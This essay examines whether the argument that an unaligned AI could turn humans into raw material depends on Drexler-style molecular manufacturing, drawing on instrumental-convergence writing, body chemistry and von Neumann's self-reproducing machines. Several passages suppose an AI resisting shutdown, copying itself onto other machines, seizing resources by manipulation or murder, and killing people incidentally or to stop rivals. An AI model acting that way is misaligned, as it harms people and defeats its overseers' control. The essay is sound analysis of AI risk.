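# Does the claim that an AI could use any atoms depend on molecular manufacturing?

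## Where the claim about atoms comes from

According to a well-known argument about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), a sufficiently powerful system could destroy humanity without bearing it any ill will. The system would pursue a goal that people did not intend and treat all the matter within its reach, including human bodies, as raw material. The best-known wording comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on AI risk, who wrote in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008) that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

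That sentence makes two claims, one about motive and one about production. The first is that an AI with an unintended goal would have a use for more matter and no reason to spare the matter in people. The second is that the AI could use that matter, because it would have a process for turning a body, a forest or a hillside into whatever the goal requires. No existing industry does this. A steelworks runs on iron ore or scrap, and a chip factory on highly purified silicon. In the 1980s the American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed a technology that would come much closer, building large products molecule by molecule. Experts still disagree about whether it could work. It is less obvious than it looks how much the argument about AI depends on Drexler's proposal, and the passage around the 2008 sentence contains evidence on both sides.

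The paper is a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, and Yudkowsky's draft is dated 31 August 2006. His remark that you consist of usable atoms closes a discussion of what he calls rapid infrastructure, meaning physical tools that let an AI act on its own timescale instead of a human one. Molecular nanotechnology is his leading example. In his account, an AI that had it could remake the solar system unopposed and would not need robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure. It could rearrange all the matter there to suit its goal, which would kill people unless the AI took some account of living things in doing so.

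So in its original context, the sentence describes an AI that already has a technology for rearranging matter in general. People who quote it alone drop that condition. But Yudkowsky wrote "molecular nanotechnology (or other rapid infrastructure)", and the words in brackets allow for a different technology. He did not name one there, or say whether it too could use any matter as input.

### Why almost any goal calls for resources

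Most of the literature on the claim about motive doesn't depend on any particular theory of manufacturing. Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, made the claim in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using the example of a chess-playing robot. Although chess is harmless, a robot that chooses its actions by how far they advance its chess can't win games once it is switched off, and it can win more with more computers to run on. Omohundro argued that unless its designers take special care, it will therefore resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. In a talk on the paper, which he posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he listed those resources as space, time, free energy (energy available to do work) and matter. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a page on his website Self-Aware Systems, he wrote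 that if others hold the resources, systems will have a motive to take them "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder".

The robot is an optimizer, a system that picks actions by how far they advance a goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called the general idea instrumental convergence. He argued that some means raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Filing a tax return, for example, serves nearly everybody's goals, but nobody feels a drive to do it. Bostrom wrote that a machine that cared only about calculating the digits of pi would in many situations have reason to acquire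 unlimited physical resources. He added in a footnote that human beings might be threats to it and "certainly constitute physical resources".

Different goals can converge on the same means. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article on a website that explains problems in AI alignment, compares making diamonds with making paperclips. The end products may have almost nothing in common, since a diamond might contain no iron, but the early steps could look much alike, because the best way to transport energy is probably similar for both goals. Energy is therefore about as general a resource as there could be. Iron is less general, because a maker of diamonds has no use for it in the product, though it may want a great deal of it for the machinery. "Matter" in Omohundro's list covers things that differ widely in how generally useful they are, and the arguments for instrumental convergence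 do little to distinguish between them.

Bostrom came closest to addressing this. He wrote that the value of resources depends on their possible uses, which depend on the available technology. With mature technology, an agent could process basic resources such as space, time and matter to serve almost any goal. Agents that can't acquire resources easily, or can't turn generic physical resources into useful infrastructure, may often find that investing in more material takes more than it returns. This remark is easy to miss because it follows several paragraphs about self-reproducing spacecraft that colonize a large part of the observable universe. But it shows a main proponent of the resource argument accepting that the motive to acquire resources depends on the means of production. An optimizer that can't use a hillside has no reason to take it, except perhaps to stop a rival from having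 it.

This concession casts doubt only on the step from "wants resources" to "can use anything", which is the step that extends the claim to human bodies. Bostrom's condition does not generally limit how much an AI would want resources. Companies and states already compete hard for ore, oil, land and electricity with ordinary technology, and they find it well worth the cost. An AI restricted to the same methods would have the same reasons to compete.

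### Feynman and Drexler on arranging atoms

The picture of matter behind the 2008 sentence is older than the worry about AI. On 29 December 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman gave a lecture to the American Physical Society at the California Institute of Technology, and the institute's magazine printed it two months later. The lecture, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman, 1960), was mostly about making things small, such as an encyclopaedia on the head of a pin, computers with wires 10 to 100 atoms across, and lathes that build smaller lathes. Towards the end, Feynman asked what would happen if people could arrange atoms one by one as they liked. He observed that until then people had dug up minerals, heated them and accepted whatever atomic arrangement nature gave them. He saw nothing in the principles of physics against placing atoms individually, and he thought a physicist might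 in principle make any substance a chemist could write down by putting the atoms where the formula has them. He added that atoms cannot be put into a chemically unstable arrangement.

Retellings of Feynman's talk often leave out his remarks about the supply of materials. He said that a computer with abilities like recognizing a face, if built from 1959 parts, might have to be the size of the Pentagon, and that there might not be enough germanium, then a common transistor material, in the world for its transistors. He proposed shrinking the parts. Volume falls with the cube of length, so a lathe at 1/4,000 of normal scale contains one part in 64 billion of the material, and a billion such lathes together contain less than 2 percent of the material in one full-sized lathe. "It doesn't cost anything for materials, you see", he told the audience, because the machines would use so little. He did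 not suggest that another element could replace the germanium, and his worry about running out makes sense only if a shortage of one element can keep a machine from being built.

Drexler built on this a quarter of a century later. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, he argued that differences in the arrangement of atoms have always separated cheap things from cherished ones, such as coal from diamonds, sand from computer chips, and cancer from healthy tissue. The atoms in soil, air and water can be rearranged into ripe strawberries. He used the term bulk technology for everything from chipped flint to silicon chips, because it handles atoms in large groups. Even a transistor of the 1980s held trillions of them. Molecular technology would handle atoms and molecules individually. As evidence that it could exist, Drexler pointed to the ribosome, a molecular machine in living cells that makes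 proteins by following instructions on a strand of RNA. He took this as proof that such machines can be programmed. He expected engineers to start from proteins and work towards tiny arms able to grip single molecules.

Drexler's opening pairs are well chosen because the raw material in each already contains most or all of the elements in the product. Coal is mostly carbon and diamond is carbon, so rearranging the atoms could turn most of a piece of coal into diamond. Strawberry plants make strawberries out of soil, air and water, so the necessary elements must be there. Sand and chips match less closely. Both contain silicon, but sand also contains oxygen, and a finished chip needs small amounts of several other elements. Drexler also distinguished processes that rearrange whole atoms, such as fire, from nuclear reactions, which alter the nuclei inside them. Machines of the sort he had in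 mind make and break the bonds between atoms but do not change the nuclei, so rearranging the atoms in coal cannot produce iron.

Drexler's opening therefore supports the claim that much of a thing's value comes from the pattern of its atoms. It does not support the stronger claim that any lump of matter could replace any other, which Drexler did not make there. But a careless reader could easily mistake the first claim for the second, and a sentence that mentions "atoms" without specifying which ones does nothing to prevent this.

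### How the two claims came to travel together

The people who developed the argument about AI knew Drexler's ideas well, and several of them moved in the same circles. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote the foreword to *Engines of Creation*, where he imagined assembling trillions of molecular devices into intelligent machines and discussed the likely effects of both nanotechnology and AI. In their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig credit Minsky with an early version of the resource argument, in which a machine set to prove the Riemann hypothesis (a famous open problem in mathematics) consumes the Earth to build supercomputers.

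Omohundro also links the claim to molecular manufacturing. On 4 November 2007, according to Self-Aware Systems (2007), he led a discussion of self-improving AI at an event of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded and later left. The institute traces its subject from Feynman's question to Drexler's book. Omohundro posted *The Basic AI Drives* later that month. Another of his 2007 papers, *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, described four drives (efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity), and he expected the drive towards efficiency to lead to atomically precise physical structures. In this version of the argument, nanotechnology is something the AI would develop. Bostrom gave it the same role when he listed molecular nanotechnology, "or some alternative still more capable", among the technologies that would serve an extremely wide range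 of goals. The feasibility of the technology still matters in this version, because no AI, however intelligent, could develop a machine that chemistry does not permit.

The nanotechnology literature also had its own story of living things being turned into raw material. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a reference book on the subject, recounts Drexler's 1986 warning that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" might copy themselves so fast that they reduced the biosphere to dust within days. Those replicators have no plan and only copy themselves. If an optimizer controlled similar machinery, the result would be close to what Yudkowsky's passage described twenty years later.

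Not all of these readers liked the combination. *For FAI*, a post on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, called molecular nanotechnology a fairly common trope there and asked whether it helped the case for "friendly" AI at all. The post objected to the phrase that making a block of diamond is just as easy as making a block of coal, among others, because it glossed over the physics. The phrase builds on Drexler's opening example, in which coal and diamond differ in how their atoms are arranged, by adding that they are equally easy to make.

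The two claims often appear together because they share a readership, but that doesn't show whether one depends on the other. Omohundro's chess robot would have reason to acquire resources even if nobody had ever thought of molecular machines, but Yudkowsky's sentence, in context, follows directly from a supposition about them.

### Premise or illustration?

Whether one claim can be true without the other depends on which means of production the AI is assumed to have, and four terms recur in writing on the subject. Molecular manufacturing is the proposed building of large products by machines that guide reactive molecules into place (many writers now call it atomically precise manufacturing). A nanofactory is a fixed, enclosed system for doing this. Open Philanthropy (2015) recorded a conversation in which Drexler described nanofactories that would use prepared small-molecule chemicals as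 feedstocks. A universal constructor, an idea from the mathematician John von Neumann, is a machine that can build anything in a specified class from a specified stock of parts, given a description. Conventional industry means mining, refining, chemistry, machining and chip-making of the kinds that exist today, with or without human workers.

Molecular manufacturing does not yet exist, and Coefficient Giving, in *Atomically precise manufacturing*, reported little consensus about whether it is feasible, how anyone would develop it, or when. If it is a premise of the argument about AI, the conclusion is uncertain for the same reasons, and anyone who thinks Drexler was wrong about the chemistry has good reason to doubt that an AI could use any atoms it liked. If it is an illustration, and the argument requires only that an AI could run mines and factories and had no reason to stop, people might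 still lose the land, energy and materials they live on even if Drexler was wrong.

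## What it could mean for matter to be interchangeable

What people mean by "an AI could use any atoms" affects how much the argument depends on molecular manufacturing. They might mean only that atoms of a given kind are all alike, or they might mean that machines could take any material apart and rebuild it as something else, or even that every lump of matter is equally useful. Only the first claim is settled physics, and it makes the others sound more plausible than they are on their own.

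### Identical atoms and different elements

Two atoms of the same isotope have the same numbers of protons and neutrons and are physically identical. No measurement can show that one carbon-12 atom came from a brain and another from a lump of coal. Isotopes of one element differ in mass but have almost the same chemistry. Natural silicon, for example, is 92 percent silicon-28 and the rest silicon-29 and silicon-30, and chipmakers normally use the mixture as it is. The atoms of one element are therefore about as fungible as anything can be, meaning that one can replace another without loss for the purpose at hand.

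Atoms of different elements are not interchangeable, because they have different numbers of protons and chemical reactions don't change those numbers. Steel is mostly iron, and an adult body contains only about 4 grams of iron. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a web page that accompanies a book on AI risk by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, overlooks this difference when it asks why flesh can't be as strong as steel, since "It's all the same atoms, after all, deep down". Its next sentence makes a sounder comparison, between the bonds in iron and the carbon bonds in diamond. Flesh contains plenty of carbon, so a body could supply the material for something as hard as steel, even though it has too little iron for steel itself.

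Changing one element into another takes a nuclear reaction. *ALICE detects the conversion of lead into gold at the LHC*, an article from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, describes one. When lead nuclei narrowly miss each other in the Large Hadron Collider, a nucleus sometimes loses three of its 82 protons and becomes gold. Between 2015 and 2018 the collider made about 86 billion gold nuclei, or 29 trillionths of a gram, and each lasted a tiny fraction of a second before it hit the machine and broke up. The ALICE team did not detect the gold directly. *Proton emission in ultraperipheral Pb–Pb collisions at √sNN = 5.02 TeV* (2024) describes how they counted the protons and neutrons that flew off and relied on a theoretical model to link three lost protons with gold.

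A collider is a poor test of what transmutation could achieve, because nobody built it to make gold. A much better test is the simulation in *Scalable Chrysopoeia via (n, 2n) Reactions Driven by Deuterium-Tritium Fusion Neutrons* (2025), by Rutkowski, Harter and Parisi of Marathon Fusion, a company with an interest in the result. It models a fusion power plant with a layer of mercury around the reacting fuel. Each fusion reaction releases a neutron with 14.1 million electronvolts of energy, which is enough to knock a neutron out of mercury-198, since that takes about 9 million. The remaining mercury-197 decays into ordinary gold with a half-life of 64 hours. In the simulation, a plant producing one gigawatt of heat made about 2 tonnes of gold a year, ten times what earlier fusion studies had predicted.

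That works out at about 32 million electronvolts of fusion energy per gold atom, roughly ten million times the energy of a bond between two carbon atoms. The energy isn't wasted, since the plant would still sell electricity, but a thousand such plants would make only 2,000 tonnes of gold a year. The sums come out well because gold sells for more than $100,000 a kilogram. They would not come out well for iron. And no commercial fusion plant exists, so the scheme remains a proposal, as does the plan in *Self-subsidizing Mercury Remediation with Fusion Reactors* (2026) to combine gold-making with the disposal of mercury. The production formula there is

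gold per second = (197/198) × m₀ × Γ × e^(−Γt),

where m₀ is the starting mass of mercury-198, t is time and Γ is the chance per second that a given atom reacts. Added up over all time, this gives 197/198 of m₀. Every gold atom uses up one atom of one particular isotope, and that isotope makes up only a tenth of natural mercury.

Even the best case for transmutation turns one scarce material into its neighbour in the periodic table. Rutkowski and colleagues list seven conditions that a raw material and its product should meet, and they find it surprising that any pair meets them. No comparable process turns the oxygen in a body into silicon, though stars make that change at temperatures above a billion degrees. Unless it could recreate those conditions, an optimizer would have to work with the elements it finds.

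Atoms of the same element also differ in how easy they are to get and use. Most of the Earth's iron is in the core, some 2,900 kilometres down, where steelworks cannot get it. The iron in blood is accessible but thinly spread. Chemical bonds also affect how useful an atom is. Carbon in coal releases energy when it burns, but carbon in limestone or carbon dioxide has already combined with oxygen, and separating them takes at least as much energy as burning the carbon would release.

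### Four grades of fungibility

The claim that matter is interchangeable has four grades, from weakest to strongest. At grade 1, a thing is usable only in its present form. At grade 2, it is usable if ordinary industry can process it. At grade 3, machines can separate it into its elements and rebuild them into anything those elements can form. At grade 4, any matter is as good as any other. The table applies the first three grades to very different materials. It omits grade 4 because every material would have the same entry.

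| | Grade 1: present form | Grade 2: ordinary industry | Grade 3: separate and rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron ore | Fill, ballast | Steel | Things made of iron, oxygen and the ore's minor elements |
| Seawater | Coolant, shipping routes | Salt, magnesium, bromine, fresh water | Things made mainly of hydrogen and oxygen, with some sodium, chlorine and magnesium |
| Forest | Shade, shelter | Timber, paper, charcoal, heat | Things made of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen, including diamond |
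| Finished chip | Computing | Scrap metal | Roughly one new chip |

For iron ore, moving from grade 2 to grade 3 adds little, because steelmakers already extract the iron, which is what makes the ore valuable. Seawater contains traces of most elements, so in principle grade 3 makes it a source of nearly everything. In practice, the traces are so dilute that seawater's usefulness as a source depends on the cost of separating them.

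Grade 3 makes the most difference to the forest. *The Woody Planet* puts the carbon in the world's plants at about 450 gigatonnes (billions of tonnes), of which about 315 are in tree stems and trunks. Industry can burn, saw or pulp wood, but a process that could turn it into diamond-like parts would make a forest a stock of strong building material. This matters a good deal for the argument about people, because a human body is much more like a forest than like iron ore.

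The chip, by contrast, is worth most intact, and an optimizer that wanted computing power would gain nothing by reducing it to elements. Being able to take everything apart does not make it worthwhile to do so. *But why would the AI kill us*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that one big reason people haven't broken cows down for spare parts is that they can't yet reassemble the parts into something more useful than a cow. On this account, grade 3 is a skill that people lack and a sufficiently capable AI would have.

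Grade 4 is true for only a few purposes. Seventy kilograms of anything will do as ballast, and an optimizer whose only goal was to pile up mass could treat all matter alike. Bostrom's remark about mature technology and basic resources may need only grade 3, though it can sound like grade 4. His examples are more living things, faster computing, backup systems and perimeter defences, and grade 3 would be enough for those if the optimizer could fit its designs to the elements at hand.

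### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, with the grade that each one needs, the argument about an AI with no concern for people goes like this:

1. More resources serve almost any goal. (No particular grade.)
2. Matter is a resource. (Grade 2 for ore and fuel, grade 3 if the claim is to cover all matter.)
3. Any matter can be converted into something useful. (Grade 3, or grade 4 if any matter must do for any purpose.)
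4. Conversion is worth its cost. (Grade 3, and cheap.)
5. The optimizer can carry it out. (Working machinery for whichever grade premise 3 assumes.)
6. Therefore the optimizer would convert everything, people included.

Premise 3 introduces the word "any." Someone who accepts only grade 2 can still accept the rest of the argument and conclude that the optimizer would convert a great deal of matter. Whether people survived would depend on how else the process affected them.

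Premise 1 holds for more goals than it first seems to. Bostrom considers an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use further resources to check the count again and again, with a smaller benefit each time. He limits this to cases where the agent has nothing better to do and using the extra resources has no relevant downside. If there is a downside, the agent at some point stops checking and needs no more matter. So for modest goals, premise 1 depends on the same thing as premise 4.

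People were arguing about premise 4 before Yudkowsky wrote his sentence about atoms. In *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, a mailing list message, Brown (1999) replied to Bostrom on this subject. Brown had doubted that a superintelligence would concern itself with anything "as prosaic as its supply of atoms". Bostrom asked why not, since being better off with the atoms "however slightly" would be reason enough. Brown answered that such a mind would invent its own ethics, which addresses motive but not how much effort it would take to use the atoms.

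Yudkowsky has defended Bostrom's principle with an example about sunlight. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he notes that the Earth blocks about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's output. An AI that had surrounded the Sun with collectors would lose only that fraction if it left a gap for the Earth. He compares asking for the gap to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 out of $170 billion, and says that Arnault would refuse. His point is that somebody who doesn't care about the benefit won't accept even a small loss to provide it. This argument works well for sunlight, which arrives at the collector ready to use, but less well for matter. An AI loses nothing by leaving a poor ore in the ground if processing it would use up more than the product is worth.

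A common objection appears in *Are we too confident about unaligned AGI killing off humanity?*, a LessWrong post that accepts that people are made of useful atoms but adds: "I don't harvest ants for atoms. There are better sources." *But why would the AI kill us* argues that an AI can harvest both the Sun and the biosphere, so the biosphere is worth harvesting if it holds more energy than it takes to get at. This is right if the AI has machinery to spare. While machines are scarce, using one on a poor source means losing what it would have produced on a rich one, and that loss has to be counted too. The ant objection is therefore a good reason to think that an optimizer would come to the poor sources late, but a weaker reason to think that it would never come to them.

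An AI that would otherwise use living tissue late might never use it if the machinery has to be invented first. Bostrom lists reasons why even a superintelligence without rivals might leave a technology undeveloped, and one is that developing it would take too many resources for the expected use. That could apply to a process good only for recovering the elements in living tissue, but not to a general process that also handled rock and wood, because its use on rock would be enough to justify developing it.

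### The human body as raw material

Human bodies are the hard case for premises 3 and 4. The table lists the main elements in a 70-kilogram adult, plus iron and silicon, which matter for machines and chips. For each element, it compares the body with a common material that is richer in it.

| Element | Mass in the body | Share of the body | A richer source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 45 kg | 65% | Water, 89% |
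| Carbon | 13 kg | 18% | Natural gas, about 75% |
| Hydrogen | 7 kg | 10% | Natural gas, about 25% |
| Nitrogen | 1.8 kg | 2.6% | Air, about 75% |
| Calcium | 1 kg | 1.4% | Limestone, up to 40% |
| Phosphorus | 0.8 kg | 1.1% | Phosphate rock, over 10% |
| Iron | 4 g | 0.006% | Good iron ore, about 60% |
| Silicon | 1 g | 0.001% | Quartz sand, about 47% |

All 8 billion people together contain a negligible amount of silicon, about 8,000 tonnes, which is as much as in a cube of ordinary rock about 22 metres on a side. Their iron would fit in one large ore carrier. Phosphorus is the strongest reason to treat the body as an ore, since it is about ten times as concentrated there as in average rock, but the rock that miners dig for phosphorus is ten times richer than the body.

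Bodies also hold energy. Burning a 70-kilogram adult who is about 12 percent fat and 20 percent protein would release roughly 650 megajoules, minus about 100 megajoules to boil off the water. One square metre of solar panel at 20 percent efficiency produces about 700 megajoules of electricity a year in a cloudy country and twice that in a desert. A body would therefore yield less energy than one square metre of panel produces in a year, and the panel would keep producing electricity after that.

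The biosphere as a whole makes better fuel than people do. *But why would the AI kill us* says, admittedly from memory, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on it. A rough calculation supports this for land. If dry plant matter is half carbon and yields 18 megajoules a kilogram, burning plants containing 450 gigatonnes of carbon would release about as much energy as the continents receive from sunlight in a week. An optimizer in a great hurry might want that energy. By the same calculation, burning every human body on Earth would release about as much energy as the planet's surface receives from sunlight in one minute.

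Of the elements in the body, carbon has the most obvious use in molecular manufacturing, but people contain very little of the world's supply. A table in *Do Bio-Ethanol and Synthetic Ethanol Produced from Air-Captured CO2 Have the Same Degree of "Greenness" and Relevance to "Fossil C"?* puts all human carbon at 0.06 gigatonnes. (Multiplying an adult's 13 kilograms by 8 billion people gives 0.1, which is too high because many people are children.) The table lists 607 gigatonnes in coal and 750 in the air, though the air now holds closer to 900. The air therefore has more than 12,000 times as much carbon as humanity does. That carbon is thinly spread, which makes air a worse source, but coal and wood can't flee and are both richer in carbon than bodies are.

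Human bodies are therefore a poor source of raw material, and an optimizer that used the Earth's materials from best to worst would leave them until near the end. One way to defend the slogan is to suppose that the optimizer eventually converts nearly the whole planet. Human bodies make up less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass, but on Bostrom's "however slightly" principle that could still be reason enough to convert them, provided that doing so takes few resources. This version requires grade 3 for almost everything, including rock that nobody would mine today.

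The other way is to drop the idea that the AI wants the atoms in people. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* allows that machines might wipe people out incidentally while harvesting the Earth's resources, and Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if an AI uses the world's resources for its own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". *But why would the AI kill us* gives the example of an AI that encloses the Sun or takes it apart, so that the Earth freezes with everyone's atoms still in place. The post also argues that an AI might kill people to stop them building a rival, a motive unrelated to what bodies contain.

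The argument that people would die as a side effect depends much less on matter being interchangeable, because the resources people need are worth far more than the material in their bodies. Yudkowsky puts the human body's power use at 100 watts. At that rate, a person uses as much energy in about 75 days as their body contains, and that energy has to come from farmland, sunlight and a tolerable climate. An expanding industry could take or spoil all of those with grade 2 technology, long before it was worth collecting the carbon in human bodies.

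## Universal constructors, from von Neumann to constructor theory

An industry that an AI expanded without human help would have to make its own machines, and the claim about atoms requires machines that can make anything from anything. In the late 1940s, John von Neumann developed a mathematical theory of machines that build machines. He was asking whether a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. That question is narrower than the claim about atoms, so his theory does not settle the claim, although its central term, "universal constructor", makes it sound as if it does.

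### The problem of complication

In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which his colleague Arthur Burks edited and completed after his death, von Neumann suggested that a machine with enough parts, properly organized, can build its equal or better, while one with too few can only build simpler machines. He proposed this threshold because machines and organisms seemed to differ. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another must contain a full description of the product plus rules for assembling it, so complication should fall with each generation. Yet organisms produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods their descendants have become more complicated. He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts, if the parts were of a dozen or two simple kinds, but admitted that he had no good estimate.

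To show that such a machine is logically possible, von Neumann described one with three units. Here φ(X) denotes a description of a machine X, recorded as a chain of rigid pieces in which a side piece stands for 1 and a gap for 0.

- The constructor, A, reads φ(X) and builds X out of the parts around it, using up the chain as it goes.
- The copier, B, turns one φ(X) into two.
- The controller, C, switches A and B on and off in the right order.

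Given φ(X), C first has B make the two copies. C then has A build X from one of them. Finally, C attaches the remaining copy to X and cuts the pair loose, so that the machine has produced X + φ(X). Since X can be any machine that A can build, it can be A + B + C, and then

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) produces (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C).

The offspring has everything the parent started with, but the parent has lost its own description. Burks pointed out that if B makes three copies instead of two, both machines end up complete.

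The scheme works because A follows the description as a list of instructions, while B copies it without interpreting it. If A had to build the description too, φ(X) would have to include a description of φ(X), which would have to include a description of itself, and so on forever. Copying a description is also easier than copying a machine, because the description is a linear chain, whereas a machine's parts connect in all directions. Von Neumann said the argument was not circular, because he had defined A, B and C for any X before he substituted them for X. Cells also use their DNA in both ways, as instructions when they make proteins and as something to copy when they divide. Von Neumann worked out his scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

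He added a fourth machine, D, which matters most for the question of resources. D can be anything that A can build. If the parent's description covers A + B + C + D, its offspring will include D, so each generation adds more copies of D as well as more machines that can make it. A random change in the part of the description that covers D passes to later generations, but a change in the part that covers A, B or C usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce.

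### A machine afloat among its own parts

In von Neumann's first version, which Burks called the kinematic model, the constructor floats on a surface amid an unlimited supply of the parts it needs. Burks reconstructed the list of parts from the notes and memories of people who heard von Neumann lecture in June 1948. Four kinds of part handle signals: one passes a signal on if either of two inputs is active, one requires both, one lets an input block another, and one generates signals. The other four are a rigid girder, a muscle that contracts when stimulated, an organ that welds parts together and an organ that cuts them apart. When a part drifts against the constructor, the constructor tests it to identify it. If the part transmits a signal, for example, it isn't a girder.

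Von Neumann said that by assuming the parts, he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half. He did not try to explain how real molecules could make up parts such as a muscle or a girder. He also left fuel and energy out of his first design. He thought of adding a battery later as another kind of part, in which case charged batteries would presumably have floated around the machine with the other parts.

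Von Neumann chose his parts deliberately. He argued that if the parts are too large and capable, such as whole organisms, the theorist has assumed what was to be explained. If they are single atoms or molecules, the theorist gets bogged down in the quantum mechanics of chemical bonds, which von Neumann considered important but a different subject. The dispute over Drexler's proposal is about that subject, which von Neumann chose his parts to avoid, so his argument can't support either side.

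The kinematic machine can only recognize, move, weld and cut its eight kinds of part. If it were placed beside iron ore and crude oil, it could not use them directly, even though the ore contains iron for girders and the oil contains carbon and hydrogen for something like muscles. It would need a mine, a smelter and a chemical works. Perhaps someone could build those from girders, muscles and switches, but the theory gives no reason to think so, and finding out would require studying smelting.

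### The cellular model and its working versions

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested a setting that would be easier to treat rigorously, and von Neumann began writing it up in 1952. In this cellular model, space is an endless grid of square cells. Each cell is in one of 29 states, and at each time step a fixed rule determines its next state from its current state and those of its four neighbours. A machine is a pattern of cell states. It builds by extending an arm into a blank region and sending pulses down the arm to change the cells there one at a time.

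Von Neumann left the design unfinished, and nobody ran a working universal constructor until 1994. Pesavento's *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* describes the one he made with Renato Nobili, which uses three extra cell states to let signals cross. It reads its tape several times: to find where the new tape should go, to measure the tape's length, to copy it, and to build and start the new pattern. One example construction took 449,127 steps, with about 127,000 spent on building and about 140,000 each on measuring and copying the tape.

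That example was not a full self-copy, which takes far longer. In 2008 William Buckley published a machine that copies itself under von Neumann's original 29-state rule, and in 2012 he and Adam Goucher published a much smaller one under the 32-state rule. The largest machine in the table follows a 1968 design by Edgar Codd that needs only eight states. But Hutton (2010), who corrected the design and built it, found that its body covered an area 22,254 cells wide and 55,601 high. On his web page *Codd's Self-Replicating Computer* (2010), he estimated that it would take 1,000 years to copy itself at 50 million steps a second.

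| Machine | States per cell | Cells in body | Cells in tape | Steps to copy itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobili and Pesavento, 1995 | 32 | 6,329 | 145,315 | 63 billion |
| Buckley, 2008 | 29 | 18,589 | 294,844 | 261 billion |
| Codd's design, built by Hutton, 2010 | 8 | over 45 million | 208 million | about 1.6 billion billion |
| Goucher and Buckley, 2012 | 32 | 3,957 | 8,920 | 180 million |

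(The step count for Codd's design follows from Hutton's estimate of the time.)

These machines confirm that von Neumann's logic works in full detail, and they give some idea of how much the difficulty of self-replication depends on the rule. Pesavento noted that Codd's use of fewer states required a more complicated constructor. cp4space's *Fully self-directed replication* (2018), a post on a mathematics blog, describes a replicator in Conway's Game of Life, where cells have only two states. By the post's measure, Life's rule contains 18 bits and the 32-state rule 168 million. The replicator in Life is so large that each frame of its video represents an hour of computing. By contrast, under a rule by Edward Fredkin, every pattern copies itself, even a photograph of Fredkin, because the rule does the copying rather than any machinery in the pattern.

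A rule can also forbid replication altogether, even if it supports a general-purpose computer. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) built an example in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*. In their one-dimensional grid, a moving "head" can carry out any computation on the cells around it, but it marks every cell it leaves, and any other head that meets a mark stops at once. Heads therefore can't pass information to each other, and the team proved that no active pattern can multiply without limit. A stronger kind of universality, the ability to simulate every other grid of the same dimension, does guarantee replicators.

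### What "universal" means

A constructor is universal only relative to a class of products and a stock of parts. *The Algorithmic Origins of Life* (2012) describes a universal constructor as a machine that can build any possible physical structure, and adds in brackets that the structure must be consistent with the available resources and the laws of physics. Without this qualification, the claim is false. The ribosome can string amino acids into an enormous variety of proteins but can't build a sugar.

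The universal constructor in von Neumann's grid can build quiescent patterns, which don't change until a pulse arrives. It builds the pattern at rest and then starts it. Some patterns, known as Gardens of Eden, have no possible predecessor under the grid's rule, so no machine could build them. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes a warning that universality in construction depends on context, and that a "universal" constructor need not belong to the class of things it can construct. According to the same passage, universality is "absurdly overkill" for a machine that only has to copy itself. In the 1980s, Christopher Langton devised small patterns called loops, which copy themselves and build nothing else.

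Von Neumann's two models have different grades of fungibility. In the kinematic model, nothing turns a girder into a muscle, so each part is usable only in its present form (grade 1). In the cellular model, five pulses can turn any blank cell into any of the nine other resting states, and a pulse of the right kind turns an occupied cell blank again. Any patch of space is then as good as any other (grade 4), and one machine could literally use another's cells for something else. Self-reproduction works in both models, so it can't be evidence for any particular grade in the real world. There, chemists and engineers have to find out what a machine can do with ore or wood.

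### Constructor theory

A more recent theory is about the real laws of physics. In *Constructor Theory* (2012), the Oxford physicist David Deutsch proposed that physicists should express all fundamental theories in terms of which transformations can be caused to happen and which can't. Physics usually predicts what will happen from initial conditions and laws of motion. Deutsch wanted statements like "nobody can build a perpetual motion machine" to be laws as exact as the conservation of energy.

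In this theory, a task is a transformation of a physical system, specified by its inputs and outputs. A constructor is whatever causes the transformation and keeps the ability to cause it again, as a catalyst does in a chemical reaction. *Counterfactuals in Macroscopic Quantum Physics* (2025) defines a task as possible if the laws of physics put no limit, short of perfection, on how well something could perform it in a repeating cycle. Deutsch and the physicist Chiara Marletto leave the constructor out of the description. In *Constructor Theory of Information* (2014), they state as their basic principle that all other laws of physics can be expressed entirely in terms of which transformations are possible, which are impossible, and why.

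Marletto's *Constructor Theory of Life* (2015) argues that self-reproduction and natural selection are possible even if the laws of physics contain no design for organisms, provided that those laws allow matter to carry digital information. It keeps von Neumann's division between a recipe that gets copied and the machinery that carries it out. It explains how accurate self-reproducers could exist, but not which raw materials a particular one could use.

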